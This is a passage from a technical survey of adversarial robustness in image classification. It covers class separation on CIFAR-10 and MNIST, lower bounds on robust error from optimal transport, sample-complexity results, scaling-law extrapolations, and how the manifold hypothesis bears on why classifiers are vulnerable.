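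Yang and colleagues also tested whether a neural network could represent such a classifier. They used a form of adversarial training to train networks of standard design on both the training and test images. Under attack at the budgets in the table, these networks correctly classified 99.98% of test images on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. When networks of the same design were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, the best reached 52%. An ordinary network is therefore large enough to be robust on these images, at least against this attack, but the experiment does not show that it would be robust on images it was not trained on.

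### From a sample to the whole distribution

The theorem of Yang and colleagues requires the whole classes to be separated, but they measured distances only between images in the datasets. Adding images can lower the smallest distance between classes but cannot raise it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any close pairs that exist must be too rare to appear in the test sets.

In high dimensions, however, a sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap. Consider two equally common classes that form bell-shaped clouds around the points μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. For an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than ‖μ‖, the distance from the origin to each centre, the least robust error that any classifier can achieve is

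Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)/σ).

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives this formula as a special case of a more general result. The attacker can shift every point of both clouds by ε towards the other class, so that the centres are only ‖μ‖ − ε from the origin. Even the best classifier for the shifted clouds makes errors at the rate in the formula, so no classifier can have a lower error rate under attack. A flat boundary halfway between the centres achieves this rate, because no attack can increase its error more than moving each point straight towards it.

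With σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 3, the lowest possible error is 0.13% without an attack, 2.3% at ε = 1 and 16% at ε = 2. At ε = 3 the two shifted clouds coincide, so no classifier can do better than random guessing. The dimension does not appear in the formula.

Suppose someone collects 25,000 points from each of these clouds in 3,072 dimensions. Two points from opposite classes are typically about 79 apart, mostly because of random variation in the 3,071 directions that don't distinguish the classes, and even the closest such pair in the sample will be more than 70 apart. No classifier can do better than guessing at a budget of 3, but half the smallest distance in the sample is over 35, so a perfectly robust classifier would seem possible at budgets up to 35. A test set with no close pairs is therefore weak evidence that the classes themselves are far apart.

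The example is relevant to the dispute over whether robustness must reduce accuracy, but it does not show that classes of photographs overlap, because photographs are not bell-shaped clouds. Yang and colleagues conclude from their measurements that image classification involves no inherent trade-off. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, find a trade-off in bell-shaped clouds when the classes are not equally common. They point out that these clouds are not separated, and that cutting off their tails to separate them would cause a large test error.

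In one of the paper's examples, one class makes up 20% of the data, σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5. By the paper's formulas, the most accurate classifier makes errors on 11.2% of unaltered inputs and 20.8% of attacked ones. The most robust classifier moves the boundary away from the larger class, which changes these rates to 13.7% and 18.6%. No classifier can achieve both 11.2% on unaltered inputs and 18.6% on attacked ones, however much data or computing power is used to train it. With three classes, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle class.

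If the two classes are equally common and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget, the same classifier is best for both accuracy and robustness. Bhagoji and colleagues show that under an ℓ∞ budget the best classifier depends on ε, so the trade-off can return. When the noise is independent and equally strong in every coordinate, the best classifier ignores any coordinate whose mean is no larger than ε, because the attacker can cancel it.

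For example, suppose σ is 1, one coordinate has a mean of ±2, depending on the class, and the other 3,071 have means of ±0.05. The most accurate classifier uses every coordinate and misclassifies only 0.03% of unaltered inputs, but an attack with ε = 0.05 raises its error rate to about 13%. A classifier that uses only the coordinate with mean ±2 misclassifies 2.3% of unaltered inputs and 2.6% of attacked ones.

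### Counting unavoidable errors

When the attacker's budget exceeds half the separation, some pairs of inputs from different classes conflict, meaning that the attacker can turn both into the same picture. The number of conflicts can greatly exceed the number of errors they force. For example, a picture mislabelled as a cat may conflict with 40 pictures of dogs, but a classifier that gets that one picture wrong can still classify all 40 dogs correctly under attack.

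The unavoidable errors can be counted by pairing conflicting pictures from the two classes, with no picture in more than one pair. Each pair forces at least one error. If a dataset has 100 pictures in each of two classes and at most 30 such pairs can be formed, every classifier gets at least 30 of the 200 pictures (15%) wrong under attack.

Some classifier also achieves exactly this number. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the size of the largest matching equals the smallest number of pictures whose removal leaves no conflicts. A classifier can therefore be robust on 170 pictures if it gives up robustness on the other 30.

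Bhagoji and colleagues extend this argument to continuous distributions with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. In their version, moving probability from an input of one class to an input of the other costs 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they don't. If the classes are equally common and C is the lowest possible average cost, then

least robust error = (1 − C)/2.

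In the example with 200 pictures, 30% of each class can move at zero transport cost, so C is 0.7 and the formula again gives 15%. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) also express the lowest possible error as a transport cost, and work out the optimal plans for several one-dimensional distributions. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines transport with the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

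These bounds apply to a dataset without any assumption about its distribution. Yang and colleagues report that the calculations by Bhagoji and colleagues and by Pydi and Jog both give an unavoidable error of zero on standard datasets at typical budgets. The measured separations imply the same result, because the bounds come from matching conflicting pairs and these datasets have none at those budgets. Bhagoji and colleagues also compared their bound with the error of robustly trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap between the bound and the networks' error widened as the budget grew, most on CIFAR-10.

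A bound from a sample is on average lower than the true limit, because a classifier can fit the particular inputs in the sample. For the two bell-shaped clouds, an extreme case, the bound from 50,000 points would still be zero at ε = 35. A positive bound therefore limits every classifier on that dataset, but a bound of zero doesn't show how well any classifier can do on new images.

### More than two classes

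With three or more classes, matching pairs can underestimate the unavoidable error. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses a conflict hypergraph, which links every group of examples from different classes that the attacker can turn into one common input. The classifier can choose its answers with some randomness, so each example has a probability q of receiving the right answer under attack. Within a linked group, these probabilities add up to at most 1, because the classifier gives the common input only one label at a time. The highest possible robust accuracy is the largest average q that obeys these limits. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a sum under linear constraints, can find it.

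If three pictures from different classes are each at ℓ2 distance s from the other two, an attacker with a budget between s/2 and s/√3 (about 0.58s) can make any two of them coincide, but not all three. The classifier can then give each picture a probability q of 1/2 of being classified correctly under attack, for an error of 50%. At larger budgets, the attacker can make all three coincide, so their q's can add up to at most 1 and the error is at least 67%. Considering only pairs would still give a lower bound of 50%.

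The ℓ∞ norm has no such intermediate stage, because the images an attacker can reach from each original image form an axis-aligned box, and if every two of these boxes overlap, all of them share a point.

The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of classes. Ignoring the larger groups reduces the computation and still gives a valid lower bound on the error, since it only removes constraints on the classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) tests this on 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Including groups of three as well as pairs gave a higher bound than pairs alone, but the difference was small when the adversarial budget was small.

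Training usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the correct label, rather than the number of errors. García Trillos and García Trillos's main contribution is to show that the best possible cross-entropy under attack obeys the same constraints on groups, but involves the average logarithm of q instead of the average q.

This can change which classifier is best. Suppose one cat picture conflicts with each of two dog pictures. To minimise errors, a classifier should accept an error on the cat and protect both dogs. But that would make the cross-entropy loss infinite, because the cat's correct label would get a probability of zero. Cross-entropy is lowest when the correct label gets a probability of 1/3 for the cat and 2/3 for each dog. If the classifier picks its answers at random with these probabilities, its expected error rises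 from 33% to 44%. If it always picks the likelier label, it errs only on the cat and its error stays at 33%.

### How robust are trained networks?

CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to make no errors on them at a budget of 8/255, but trained networks make many. By early 2024, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, was 71%, compared with about 46% for the 2017 networks of Mądry and colleagues. These figures are upper estimates, because RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 74%, while the best accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100%.

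On Restricted ImageNet, half the separation is 18 times the perturbation budget, but the best network that Yang and colleagues trained in 2020 misclassified 18% of images under a PGD attack. Across the four datasets, a larger separation relative to the budget does not reliably mean higher robust accuracy. The ratio is almost the same for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the group's best networks reached nearly 99% robust accuracy on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10.

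Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether larger networks and more data would close the gap on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images made by image generators. They then fitted the results to a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

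where N is the number of parameters, D is here the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. B and E also depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones.

The fit showed that earlier record-setting networks used computing power inefficiently. By balancing network size and data better, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record with a network that took 20% less computation to train and 70% less to run. Their best network trained on 300 million artificial images and needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

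According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. Reaching the estimated human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

This extrapolation goes about a billion times beyond the largest training run, so the exact level of the plateau is uncertain. It also assumes the same family of networks and the same training method. E is the loss that would remain after unlimited scaling of this method, and another method might reduce it. Unlike the transport bounds, the plateau is therefore not a limit on all classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress requires more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, not just larger scale.

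### Attacked images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would score only about 90% on the attacked CIFAR-10 test set, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original labels. For example, people no longer agreed that a picture of a horse showed a horse after AutoAttack altered it. If the 26% of images that the network gets wrong include all those that no longer fit their labels, such images account for about two-fifths of its failures.

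Bartoldson and colleagues made their images by attacking a robust network. They cite earlier experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robustly trained networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The estimate of 10% therefore need not apply to attacks on other networks, even at the same budget.

This result is compatible with the measured separation, which includes only images in the dataset. An attacker needs 27 brightness steps to make two CIFAR-10 images from different classes coincide, but eight steps can change what people see because an altered horse can look like a deer without being close to any deer photograph in the dataset. The boundary between what people call a horse and what they call a deer may therefore be much closer to some images than the nearest deer in the dataset is.

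These images also limit what the benchmark can measure, because it counts the original label as correct even when people no longer agree with it. A classifier that always matched people's labels would score about 90%. A classifier can score higher, as the networks trained on the test images did, but only by giving altered images labels that people would reject. Bartoldson and colleagues propose requiring attacks to produce images that still fit their labels.

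### Is pixel distance the right measure?

A change that people barely notice can also be large in ℓ∞ distance. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves a picture by 1, the greatest possible ℓ∞ distance. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can move it almost as far if it contains a sharp edge. The shifted photograph is then farther from the original than some CIFAR-10 images of different classes are from each other.

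Separation in other norms has to be measured directly. An ℓ∞ separation of 0.212 guarantees an ℓ2 separation of only 0.212, because two images could differ in just one coordinate. Half of that is 0.106, less than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that researchers often use for CIFAR-10. The true ℓ2 separation is probably much larger, since different photographs differ in many pixels, but we can't infer this from the ℓ∞ measurement.

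In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) argue that no single distance captures all the changes people fail to notice, such as small shifts and rotations or changes to a few pixels. They then ask what happens if a classifier's designer doesn't know which distance will limit the attacker.

In a simplified version of their artificial task, each input consists of three copies of the correct label, each encrypted with its own very long key. The attacker can replace one copy, and the distance determines which one. If the designer knows the distance in advance, the classifier needs to store only one key, for a copy the attacker cannot change. If the attacker chooses the distance after training, a classifier with one key fails because the attacker can replace the copy it reads. A classifier with all three keys can take a majority vote and remain robust.

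The full construction uses n encrypted copies and makes the difference in size much larger. A classifier of size ℓ is enough if the distance is known, and one of size nℓ is enough for every distance in the family. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who chooses the distance afterwards can fool any efficient classifier smaller than nℓ/2. A task can therefore have a small robust classifier for each distance but no small classifier that is robust at all of them. The proof depends on encryption, so it does not show that the same is true of photographs.

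## What does sphere packing say about robust classification?

A robust classifier resembles an error-correcting code. To protect messages from noise, a sender uses only a small set of codewords that differ from each other in many places. If any two codewords are more than 2ε apart and the noise moves a message by at most ε, the receiver can always recover the original by picking the nearest codeword. Geometrically, the balls of radius ε around the codewords do not overlap. For robust classification, the balls around inputs of different classes must not overlap either, but those around inputs of the same class may.

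The comparison is limited because an engineer can choose the positions of codewords but not those of cat and dog photographs. The receiver also has the full list of codewords, while a learner sees only a sample from each class. Whether the space has room for well-separated classes is therefore a separate question from how many examples a learner needs to locate them.

### Room for well-separated classes

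The packing number P(ε) of a set K is the largest number of points in K whose ε-balls do not overlap. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-balls that together reach every point of K. They are related by

N(2ε) ≤ P(ε) ≤ N(ε).

The right-hand inequality holds because a covering ball can contain only one centre of the packing: two centres in the same ball would be at most 2ε apart. For the left-hand one, take a packing with no room for another ball. Every point of K is then within 2ε of some centre, so balls of twice the radius around the same centres cover K. The balls of a cover need at least as much total volume as K, which gives

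P(ε) ≥ Vol(K) / Vol(ball of radius 2ε).

In the other direction, the balls of a packing all fit inside K enlarged by ε, so P(ε) is at most the volume of that enlarged set divided by the volume of one ε-ball.

For the ℓ∞ norm, we can calculate exactly how many non-overlapping balls fit. The 16 brightness values 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255 are 17 steps apart, so changing each by up to eight steps, the attacker's budget, cannot make any two of them equal. Two different pictures built only from these values therefore have non-overlapping balls, and there are 16^3,072 such pictures in the CIFAR-10 format, or about 10^3,699. No other arrangement fits more balls. If we cut each axis into 16 equal intervals, each is slightly shorter than 16 steps, so any larger set would have two centres in the same small box, and their balls would overlap.

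The volume bound gives a similar result for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A ball of radius 1 has a tiny volume in 3,072 dimensions, so more than 10^3,465 balls of radius 0.5 fit in the cube without overlapping. Together they fill only about one part in 10^925 of it. The concentration theorems for the ℓ2 norm apply to classes that occupy a substantial fraction of the cube. They don't apply to a code like this one because its balls leave nearly all of the cube empty.

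These counts are calculated for a cube with no data in it. They prove that ten classes, or even ten billion, could be far enough apart at the usual budgets, so lack of room does not limit robustness. Whether real classes are that far apart has to be measured, and the class separation that Yang and colleagues found is evidence that they are.

A spherical code is a packing of points on a sphere with at least a given angle between every pair. We can build one by adding points one at a time, each outside the caps around the earlier ones. By the cap bound from the first section, a cap with an angular radius of 84 degrees covers at most about two parts in ten million of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions. About five million points therefore fit with at least 84 degrees between every pair, although at most 3,072 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. This surplus of nearly perpendicular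 directions also lets networks pack many features into shared directions. With a minimum angle of 60 degrees, more than 10^191 points fit.

### Learning without the list of codewords

Suppose a learner knows only that some robust classifier exists. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that enough examples will always do. If a classifier exists that is perfectly robust at an ℓ∞ distance of δ, then the nearest-neighbour rule reaches an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at a budget of δ/2, given

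37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d

training examples, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up.

The proof covers the cube with ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes, each at most δ wide. Inputs of different classes are at least 2δ apart, so a training example in the same box as a test input has the same label. An attack of size δ/2 leaves the input within 3δ/2 of that example and at least 3δ/2 from every example of another class. The rule can therefore fail only on inputs whose box contains no training example. With 37 times as many training examples as boxes, these inputs make up less than 1% of the data on average. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 8/255, there are 32 boxes along each axis, so this requires more than 10^4,625 training images.

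A cleverer method might need far fewer, but Prach and Lampert also construct tasks for which no method does. Every coordinate except the last is randomly 1 or −1, so together they specify a corner of a cube. An arbitrary table assigns a label to each corner. The last coordinate is tiny, say 0.01 or −0.01, and its sign is the label. A learner that uses only the last coordinate is always right on unaltered inputs. A robust classifier also exists. It rounds the other coordinates to 1 or −1 and looks up the label in the table, so it withstands any change smaller than 1.

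However, the learner has to know the table to learn that robust classifier. An attacker can set the last coordinate to zero, and the learner can then only guess the label of any corner it has not seen. In 23 dimensions there are 2^22 corners, about four million, and 50,000 training examples reveal the labels of at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all possible tables, the robust accuracy of any learning method is then below 51%. The number of examples needed grows like 2^d, so both bounds are exponential in the input dimension, though with different bases.

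The exponential number of examples needed here is consistent with the result of Bubeck and colleagues that the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible tasks. There is one task for every table, so there are 2^(2^(d−1)) tasks, and the logarithm of that number is exponential in d. The learner needs exponentially many examples because it knows so little in advance about which inputs share a label.

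### Covering a thin tube instead of the whole cube

Placing boxes across the whole cube is wasteful if the data occupy only a thin part of it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a smooth surface of intrinsic dimension k in a d-dimensional space. A robust classifier must be correct at every point within ε of the surface, and these points form a d-dimensional tube.

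Two learners can be compared by how densely the training examples must cover each class. In a simple case, the two classes are flat, parallel k-dimensional pieces a distance of 2 apart. One learner is the nearest-neighbour rule. The other is an idealised form of adversarial training, which is right within a distance of 1 of every training example and may give any answer elsewhere. Suppose every point of a class is within δ of a training example from that class. An attacked point lies up to ε off its own plane, so by Pythagoras it is within √(ε² + δ²) of an example with the right label.

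- The ball-based learner needs this distance to be at most 1, so δ can be at most √(1 − ε²).
- The nearest-neighbour rule needs it to be at most 2 − ε, the distance to the other plane, so δ can be as large as 2√(1 − ε).

The number of examples is proportional to 1/δ^k, so the ball-based learner needs 2^k/(1 + ε)^(k/2) times as many, which is at least 2^(k/2) for any budget below 1. At ε = 0.5, the ratio is 2.7 for planes (k = 2) and about 920,000 for k = 28.

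The input dimension d appears in neither requirement, but it matters if the balls have the same radius as the tube, as they do when engineers train and test at the same perturbation budget. A point on the edge of the tube is then covered only by the ball around the example directly beneath it, so no finite number of examples on the plane covers the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that even if the balls can be centred anywhere, the number needed grows at least as fast as (d − k)^(k/2), which is polynomial in d and exponential in k. For example, a grid of 225 balls of radius 1 covers a flat square of side 20 in any number of dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, covering the tube of radius 1 around that square takes at least 195,000 such balls, and the original 225 fill at most 0.12% of the tube's volume.

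Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then trained networks on 450 points from two such squares, 225 per square, using PGD attacks that could move a point by up to 1. They tested at the points farthest from the training grid. Attacks still succeeded with changes shorter than 1, and adding dimensions made the necessary changes shorter still. Training on 1,682 and 6,498 points made the network more robust, but even with 6,498 it was less robust than the nearest-neighbour rule, which made no errors with 450.

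The test favours nearest neighbours because the grids on the two squares line up, which puts the rule's boundary exactly halfway between the squares. The rule did less well on MNIST digits. When an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 targeted an adversarially trained network, the network's accuracy fell to zero, but the rule still classified 78% of the digits correctly. An attack designed for nearest neighbours made the rule misclassify digits but did not change the network's answers.

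### How many artificial examples does it take?

When real examples are scarce, engineers can add altered copies of them, which is called data augmentation. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) ask in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* how many copies guarantee that every classifier that fits the enlarged dataset has a positive margin on the original one.

In d dimensions, linear classifiers need at least d + 1 added points to guarantee a positive margin. With fewer, some linear boundary fits all the data but passes through a training example. Exactly d + 1 points can guarantee the largest possible margin, but placing them requires already knowing the boundary that achieves it. If the added points have to stay close to the training examples, some datasets need at least as many added points as training examples.

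Rajput and colleagues also consider "respectful" classifiers, which may have curved boundaries but give one label to everything enclosed by a small cluster of points from the same class. Enclosing one point in d dimensions takes d + 1 others, so some datasets need about d + 1 copies of each example. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that would be about 154 million copies.

Random copies are much less efficient if the noise is short. Suppose each copy adds noise of length r in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − p, some linear classifier that fits all M copies has a margin of at most

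r × √(2·ln(M/p)/d).

With a billion copies in 3,072 dimensions and p = 1%, the guaranteed margin is 13% of the noise length. Guaranteeing a margin of half the noise length would require more than 10^164 copies.

Longer noise removes the need for exponentially many copies. Because random noise runs mostly parallel to the boundary, it can be many times longer than the margin before copies land on the wrong side. Rajput and colleagues prove that if the noise is nearly √d times as long as the largest possible margin, up to a logarithmic factor, on the order of n·d² copies of n examples are enough to guarantee a fixed fraction of that margin. Much longer noise mixes the classes so thoroughly that no linear classifier fits the data.

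Adversarial training adds points chosen by an attack instead of at random. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can also take exponentially long. The proof uses spherical codes and starts with two training points on opposite sides of the origin, one per class. In each round, an attacker adds the adversarial examples for the current linear classifier, and the learner switches to any linear classifier that fits everything seen so far. In the worst case, the learner keeps choosing boundaries with a small margin, each facing in a direction far from all the earlier ones. The stored adversarial examples were made for earlier boundaries and do not rule out the new one. This can continue for as many rounds as the code has points, which is exponential in d for a fixed margin.

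Gradient steps avoid this problem. If the largest possible margin is γ and the attacker can move an input by at most α, Charles and colleagues show that gradient descent on adversarial examples reaches a margin of α in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − α). A version of the perceptron, a classic algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake, needs at most ((1 + α)/(γ − α))² corrections when no input is longer than 1. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.25, that is 25 corrections in any number of dimensions. The exponential bound therefore applies to a learner that may pick the worst classifier that fits, not to the way people train linear classifiers. Neither result covers neural networks.

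### Does more data make networks more robust?

Prach and Lampert trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, using the same total computation for each. The networks had a Lipschitz constant of 1, which made it possible to certify each prediction. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. More computation on the same data helped much less.

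The networks were large enough to fit their training data. One reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a perturbation budget of 1, but did far worse on test images. Depending on the loss function, the same architecture reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, so the architecture does not prevent learning in general.

Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 resembles their artificial task, which has a tiny but informative last coordinate, by keeping only some of the principal components of the images. They trained a standard network for ordinary accuracy and a 1-Lipschitz network for certified robust accuracy. The table gives results on test images.

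| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network reaches 85% accuracy with them alone. A small attack can erase such faint signals, and the robust network does no better than guessing from them. This matches the artificial task. But these components cannot explain most of the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy, because the gap is still 30 points without them, compared with 32 for the full images.

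At five points per doubling, going from 62% to 90% would take about 50 times as much data. That is not an exponential barrier, but the trend may not last. When Prach and Lampert trained their 1-Lipschitz networks on up to a million additional artificial images, the gains shrank unless they also enlarged the networks. Another group's more carefully designed 1-Lipschitz network reached 78.1% with a million artificial images.

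The nearest-neighbour rule would need far more training images. Prach and Lampert measured how the distance from a test image to its nearest training image falls as the dataset grows. In k dimensions, this distance falls as n^(−1/k), where n is the number of training images, and the measurements fit a k of about 28. Halving the distance therefore takes about 270 million (2^28) times as many images, and reducing it to an ℓ2 distance of about 1 takes at least 10^31 images. This figure is rough because it extrapolates from at most 50,000 images. It is still far smaller than the 10^4,625 for covering the whole cube, because the exponent is 28 instead of 3,072.

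### An exponential bound from concentration

Even a task with a simple answer can require exponentially many examples if the inputs are concentrated. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves this for "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, where a learner must reach a low error rate with high probability. The proof uses the error-region definition of an adversarial example.

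1. Take a learner with m examples, and two possible true rules that disagree on only one input in 100m. With 99% probability, no training example falls where they disagree, so the learner cannot tell which rule is true.
2. For at least one of the rules, the learner therefore has about an even chance of getting half of the disputed region wrong. Its error rate is then at least 1 in 200m.
3. In a concentrated space, nearly every input is close to a set of errors of that size.

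Flat boundaries through the centre of a Gaussian distribution meet the conditions, since tilting one slightly changes the classification of an arbitrarily small fraction of inputs. With a million examples in 3,072 dimensions, the error rate is at least 5 in a billion, so by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality 99% of inputs lie within a distance of 8.1 of an error. A typical input is 55.4 from the centre. Keeping errors half that distance from typical inputs would take about 10^139 examples.

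The bound weakens quickly for shorter attacks. At a tenth of the typical length, it falls below ten examples, and most attacks on images are even shorter in relative terms. In this example, half of all inputs also lie within 0.67 of the true boundary, so a change of length 8.1 can easily move an input into the other class. Under the corrupted-instance definition, which counts only the original label as correct, no classifier could withstand such changes, however much data it was trained on.

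Diochnos and colleagues do not settle how many training examples a learner needs to classify photographs robustly. Their premise looks doubtful for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, where Prescott and colleagues found very little concentration. The result becomes stronger if the attacker can also delete a small share of the training examples. The attacker can then remove every example on which the two rules disagree, which leaves the learner unable to choose between them, however large the dataset.

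### Why do some tasks need only polynomially more data?

In Schmidt and colleagues' model of two Gaussian clouds, the extra data needed for robust classification grows only polynomially with the dimension d. Prach and Lampert state the lower bound more precisely, as about ε²√d/log d examples for ℓ∞ perturbations of size at most ε.

A simple learner shows where the √d comes from. Let the clouds have centres μ and −μ, with every coordinate of μ about 1 in size, and noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The learner flips the sign of the examples from the second cloud, averages all n examples to estimate μ, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The estimate is off by about σ/√n in each coordinate. On ordinary inputs these errors largely cancel, and one example is enough if σ is not much larger than d^(1/4). An attacker chooses the sign of the change to each coordinate,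 so the errors add up. The attack lowers the score by about εdσ/√n, compared with a typical score of about d, so the learner needs about ε²σ² examples, which is ε²√d when σ = d^(1/4).

This learner has to estimate only d numbers, and every example carries information about all of them. In Prach and Lampert's construction, the learner has to find 2^(d−1) unrelated labels, and each example reveals one. Both tasks have high-dimensional inputs and a simple, accurate classifier, but they differ in how much the learner may assume about the classes.

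| Result | What the learner may assume | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Two bell-shaped clouds with unknown centres | At least about ε²√d/log d |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One of N tasks, each with a robust classifier | At most about log N |
| Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, nearest neighbours | Flat, separated classes with k dimensions | Exponential in k, independent of d |
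| Prach and Lampert, lower bound | Any labelling of the corners of a cube | About 2^d |
| Prach and Lampert, upper bound | Only that a robust classifier exists | At most 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d |
| Diochnos and colleagues | A simple rule, with concentrated inputs | Exponential in d if the budget is a fixed share of the typical length |

For photographs, the most important difference is which dimension appears in the exponent. If the images vary in about 28 directions, a method that relies only on distances needs a number of training images exponential in 28, which is still out of reach. Prach and Lampert's networks certified 62% of test images after training on just 50,000, so they must use regularities in the images that a rule based only on distances does not.

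## Does it matter that images lie near a low-dimensional surface?

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, but in photographs these values don't vary independently. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and an object's appearance changes in a limited number of ways as the object turns, moves or is lit differently. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a smooth surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The dimension of this surface is the intrinsic dimension of the data, and the number of remaining dimensions is its codimension.

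A low-dimensional surface can bend through many dimensions. For example, pictures of a white bar sliding across a black background form a curve, because one number, the bar's position, determines each picture. But bars that don't overlap light up entirely different pixels, so the curve keeps turning in new directions, and a flat subspace needs many dimensions to contain it.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of two datasets with three methods that use only small neighbourhoods of images. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, instead fitted a single flat subspace and counted the principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance.

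| Dataset | Input dimension | Local principal components | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours | Flat subspace with 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13 | 15 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 28 | 32 | 216 |

The local methods differ even on which dataset has more dimensions, but every estimate is far below the input dimension. However, the hypothesis is only approximately true. Prach and Lampert found that in CIFAR-10, directions in which images barely vary can still carry information about the label.

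### Tilting a boundary without changing a label

If all the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, accuracy depends only on the labels a classifier gives there, so equally accurate classifiers can differ off the surface. For example, suppose one class lies on the segment in the plane from x = 1 to x = 2 at height 0.01, and the other on the segment from x = −2 to x = −1 at height −0.01. The vertical boundary x = 0 separates them perfectly and is at least 1 away from every point.

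If the boundary is tilted until it runs almost along the two lines, falling by only 0.01 for each unit to the right, it still classifies every point correctly, but every point is now between 0.02 and 0.03 away from it. An attacker can change the label of a point on the right by moving it straight down by about 0.03. The point ends up in an empty part of the plane, still about 2 or more away from the other class.

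Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, prove that if the data don't vary in some direction, any linear classifier's boundary can be tilted towards that direction by any angle short of 90 degrees without changing any labels. The tilt can shrink the margin almost to zero. If the data vary slightly in that direction, only a few labels change. In one example, the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of 0.2% of the points.

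Whether a classifier's boundary tilts in this way depends on how it is trained. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines, which are linear classifiers fitted to have a wide margin, with different amounts of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). With strong regularisation, the boundary approached the one halfway between the two class averages. When regularisation was weak, the boundary tilted along low-variance directions to fit accidental details of the training data, and small attacks succeeded.

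Tanay and Griffin also enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side and added slight noise. This multiplied the dimension by 51, and nearly all the new directions contained only noise. The error rate stayed at 2.7%, and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side of the picture. They argue that this result counts against the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, because the classifier's total grows with the dimension as fast as the attack's effect on it. The experiment also suggests that adding directions without useful information is not enough to make a classifier fragile.

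### The tube around the surface

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell extend the argument to curved surfaces and to any kind of classifier. As the previous section explained, a robust classifier has to be correct throughout a tube around the surface, and training examples cover very little of that tube. A classifier can therefore be right everywhere on the surface and wrong close to it, and each unused direction gives an attacker another way to leave the surface. Gilmer and colleagues' spheres are different because they have 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, and the errors lie on the spheres themselves.

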